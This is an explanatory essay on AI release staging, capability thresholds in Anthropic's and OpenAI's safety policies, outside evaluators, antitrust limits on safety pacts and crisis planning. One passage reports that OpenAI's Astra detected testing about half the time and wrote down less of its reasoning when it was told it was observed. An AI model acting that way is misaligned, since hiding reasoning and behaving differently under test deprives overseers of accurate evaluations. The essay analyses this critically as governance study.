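The gaps between these releases gave researchers time to compare versions. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each one. The May version scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full version 6.91, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI also reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. A much longer delay would have achieved little, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published a model of about the same size in August, using roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. Most researchers had to wait nine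 months to study the full model, and some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

OpenAI could not undo any of these steps because it was publishing the model's weights. It could only decline to take the next one. In 2020, it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and gave access to approved applicants, so it could also reverse a step.

Anthropic used staging for a different purpose in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies to give them a head start on fixing their software. That limited release could not have revealed the flaw that led the government to suspend Fable 5 in June, because the flaw was in safeguards that Anthropic added later.

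OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra by function as well as by user. The public version, released in September, refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers was to get the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios.

Restricted access can shut out people who urgently need the model. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, a commercial model's guardrails hindered it. After the June suspension, only vetted American organisations got Mythos 5 back, so a European hospital had to hope that its software suppliers were on the list. Official testers can also miss out. Mondaq reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, before releasing it. This was the first time that had happened with a major model.

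### What a small release can miss

Suppose a model fails badly once in every 10,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, while a trial of 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. As a rule of thumb, a developer that wants to be 95 percent sure of seeing a failure at least once needs this many uses:

Uses needed ≈ 3 ÷ (how often the failure happens per use)

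Small release stages reveal common faults but miss rare ones. If a failure would be catastrophic the first time, the developer has to look for milder warning signs rather than wait for it to happen.

The choice of first users also matters. A bank that uses a model to find security flaws in its own software can tell the developer how well the model finds them, but not what a criminal would do with the model.

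The model may also behave differently when it is being watched. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

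Rodriguez uses this to argue that companies won't slow down on their own. The limits on Astra's hacking functions are a partial answer to her argument, because they reduce what a criminal could do with the model if OpenAI has misjudged it. They offer much less protection if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. Releasing it to more users might reveal such behaviour, but would also put those users at risk from it.

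A developer can still rush through the stages. If it hasn't decided beforehand what result would justify wider access, it will face the same commercial pressure at every step.

### How a capability threshold works

A company that sets a threshold in a quiet month doesn't know which launch the threshold will delay or what a rival will have released by then, so it can consider the danger without thinking about a particular product. When a model later crosses the threshold, staff who want to hold it back can point to a rule their managers have already accepted.

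Banking has a stronger version of these thresholds, because banks cannot rewrite the system regulators use to score them, whereas AI developers mostly write their own. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a set level automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, 2026).

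Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds:

| Danger | A model crosses the threshold if | What Anthropic thinks every developer should then show |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
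| New types of weapon | It can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same for well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage by AI | People rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly do lasting damage | It will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress | State-backed thieves and the company's own staff, including its chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe, and nor would the model itself |

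Anthropic recommends the standards in the last column for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them if other companies don't. It separately lists steps it plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its present safeguards against weapons misuse and logging all critical AI development work.

The evidence comes from tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and from attempts to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic puts this evidence into a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part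 of its board.

OpenAI's 2025 framework works similarly. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In hacking, "Critical" roughly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A staff group advises the company's leaders, who decide, and the board can overrule them. At both companies, then, executives make the first decision, and their company loses revenue if they delay.

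AI companies often have room to choose the answer they prefer when they judge whether they have crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubled pace of progress, defined as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up is right at that threshold, but it is so uncertain that Anthropic could reasonably decide either way. If Anthropic decides it has crossed the threshold, outside review becomes compulsory for any heavily redacted report.

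Anthropic also changed this threshold in July. A model no longer crosses it if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow research enough to keep overall progress steady. The company says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation makes sense, but it comes from the company that would have to follow the rule.

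### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, sorted safeguards into levels and tied each level to what a model could do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central sentence, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe this as a commitment to pause.

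Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced it with narrower promises. Anthropic now commits to a delay in only two situations, both involving a model capable enough to automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only while it keeps a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. It can still choose to delay at other times, as it did with its next model in November.

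Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
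- It had hoped that governments would act once models crossed the thresholds, and US federal policy had moved towards competitiveness instead.
- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The new policy adds that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

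In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The policy's changelog contains a possible example. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, and it put that standard's safeguards into force the same month. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That may well be right, but loosening the standard just before it took effect invites suspicion.

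Ambiguous test results are a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic had been applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, and could have continued. The argument about careless rivals is much better. But Anthropic must have known in 2023 that it would have rivals, and a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds even when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic also conceded in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

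Holden Karnofsky is more forgiving of such changes. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares commitments of this kind to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. It argues that waiting for mature research could take decades, so critics should ask how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. Anthropic does well on frequency, with five versions between February and July 2026. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, but his argument is sensible for choosing safeguards, where everyone is still learning. It works much less well for promises to the public or to rivals, who need to know that the company won't revise a promise when keeping it starts to cost money.

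The old pledge did achieve something. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish such frameworks.

### OpenAI applied its rule to Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By then the company had already paused some training and tightened its security. A threshold OpenAI wrote before Astra existed therefore seems to have influenced an expensive decision. It is hard to know how much the threshold mattered, because the Hugging Face break-in only weeks earlier would have made any company more careful.

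The rule also left OpenAI a lot of freedom. It required adequate safeguards rather than a halt, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were adequate. The rollout began two days after the announcement.

Another weakness, Rodriguez points out, is that since 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Still, both companies' rules now depend partly on what their rivals do, so one careless developer could give all the others a reason to loosen theirs.

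### Making promises that rivals can believe

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause. If both pause, each gains 10, because the world is safer and neither falls behind. A company that pauses alone loses 20. A company that carries on gets 0 whatever the other does. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, then pausing is worthwhile when:

10p − 20(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3

When two rival companies both want to pause but neither trusts the other to do so, they may need only an outside examiner who can confirm that each has stopped.

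Now suppose a company that carries on while its rival pauses gains 15. Carrying on is then the better choice, however likely the rival is to pause. An examiner can help only by exposing the cheating quickly enough for the rival to resume before the cheat gains much. Otherwise, someone needs the power to stop the cheat. Developers claim to be in the first situation, but critics suspect they are in the second.

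Embedded evaluators are the main proposal for building trust. Amodei wants each frontier developer to give an outside team continuing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed. Amodei says the White House accord advocated similar steps.

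Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. But on-site supervision did not stop JPMorgan Chase from losing about 6 billion dollars in 2012 on trades made in London, although one regulator alone had about 65 examiners working at the bank. AI evaluators also lack the legal powers of bank supervisors and are there only at the company's invitation.

Outside evaluators can learn things that the public can't. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages it had removed from the public version of its risk report. METR also has money to do more, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But access creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target.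 METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its risk reports address some obvious conflicts of interest. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI developers for their income. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise anything as long as they leave out confidential details, but they can't delay a model. A separate yearly review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

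Mowshowitz thinks such tests and audits are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that a developer could satisfy almost any requirement for a risk report without taking it seriously, and he names xAI and Meta as companies that might. A regulator with the power to block a model would be a better safeguard against that, and Amodei now supports one. Amodei would also require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A company could then no longer drop a threshold in the next version of its safety policy.

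Employees can check a company's conduct with fewer resources than outside evaluators need, and they may know which documents the company hasn't shared with those evaluators. Anthropic shares the full risk report with at least 200 of its staff and lets them report violations anonymously. Wiblin sees signs that legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies could win a very large majority in Congress.

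### When competitors agree to slow down

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to produce less are among the clearest violations, and a pact between developers to train fewer models might count as an agreement of that kind. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, and he has asked for a narrow waiver.

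Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition. The US government also accused American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled.

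Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. In September he said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or making it harder for smaller companies to compete, according to Mondaq. His suspicion is reasonable, because developers who slowed down together would save a lot of money on training and keep their places in the market, so they might want an agreement even if it did nothing for safety. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but Anthropic would not decide whether they do.

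Companies can avoid much of the antitrust risk by announcing their own precautions without consulting one another, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators. Sharing safety information is also much less risky than agreeing on a pace. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were already offering legal advice on the subject by November in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A law that imposes the same delay on every frontier developer would require no agreement between them.

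If Congress grants an antitrust waiver for AI, it could follow the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used the act in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A similar waiver for AI could cover only listed safety measures, require an antitrust official at every meeting and expire after two years.

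### Chatham House's plan for a crisis

Countries that cannot agree on AI now might do so after a disaster. In a March 2026 Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues consider binding global rules close to impossible at present, because the United States and China each want to win the AI race and governments have far less money and expertise than the companies they would have to regulate. A crisis could briefly change this, but Wilkinson and colleagues don't want one, and they call preparing for it second-best.

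They reviewed existing research, interviewed crisis experts in 2025 and compared three crises that had produced very different responses.

| Crisis | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks and finance ministries used powers they already had | Stricter banking rules and closer international monitoring |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Technical experts in companies and government shared information informally | Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally |
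| Covid-19 | Each country improvised | Little lasting machinery for the next global emergency |

WannaCry was a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service 92 million pounds. A fix for the flaw it exploited had been available for two months, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Covid-19 did far more harm but led to less cooperation, which the paper attributes to a weak World Health Organization and to disputes about where the virus came from and which experts to trust.

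Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it harms all the major powers alike, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist and someone has recognised authority to act. This hypothesis is plausible, but it can't be tested on the same three cases it came from. They also deliberately avoid saying what good AI governance would look like, so their cases show how rules come about but not whether the rules are worth having.

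Most of the recommendations are about preparation. Diplomats would draft treaties in advance, as they did with the 2016 deal to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which existed in draft for years before countries adopted it. Government testing institutes would get a formal role in emergencies, and developers would build in ways to shut their models down.

The boldest proposal is for emergency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. A government could then demand data from companies at short notice, temporarily restrict their operations and alert other countries. Courts would set limits, and the government would have to be open about what it did. But the paper doesn't specify what would trigger the powers, how long the restrictions could last or who could end them.

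### Do prepared plans prevent panic?

With a plan agreed in advance, frightened officials have a better option than an improvised measure like the Fable suspension. Fist and colleagues fear that a public backlash against AI will lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They would rather define now the point at which automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If a developer crossed that point, the government would give it incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

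But a plan can also speed up a bad decision. The Justice Department had wanted many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers for years, and Congress had refused. The drafts were ready when the September 11 attacks came, and Congress soon passed them. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes" and make coordination easier. They regard this as an opportunity, but people who have already drafted a bad bill could use it too.

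Having only one plan is especially dangerous. On 1 August 1914, the German emperor briefly believed that France might stay out of the war, and he asked his chief of staff to send the whole army against Russia. The general replied that this was impossible because the army's plan began with an attack in the west. Historians disagree about how much such plans caused the war, but this one limited the emperor's choices.

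Automatic triggers add the problem of false alarms. Suppose a real AI emergency occurs in one quarter out of every hundred. A trigger detects 95 percent of real emergencies but also goes off in 5 percent of quiet quarters. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

About five in six of the trigger's alarms would be false, even though it looks accurate. Developers might also avoid running a test that could set it off, much as traders sell before a trading halt.

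The first response to a trigger should be mild and short. It could require a developer to hand over its records and keep the model off the internet for three days, while a named official checks whether the alarm is real. A longer restriction would need the official's written reasons. After a few weeks, it would also need a vote in the legislature, with a larger majority for each renewal, as Ackerman proposed. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that decision-makers rehearse crises beforehand. Some rehearsals should simulate false alarms, so that officials also practise lifting restrictions.
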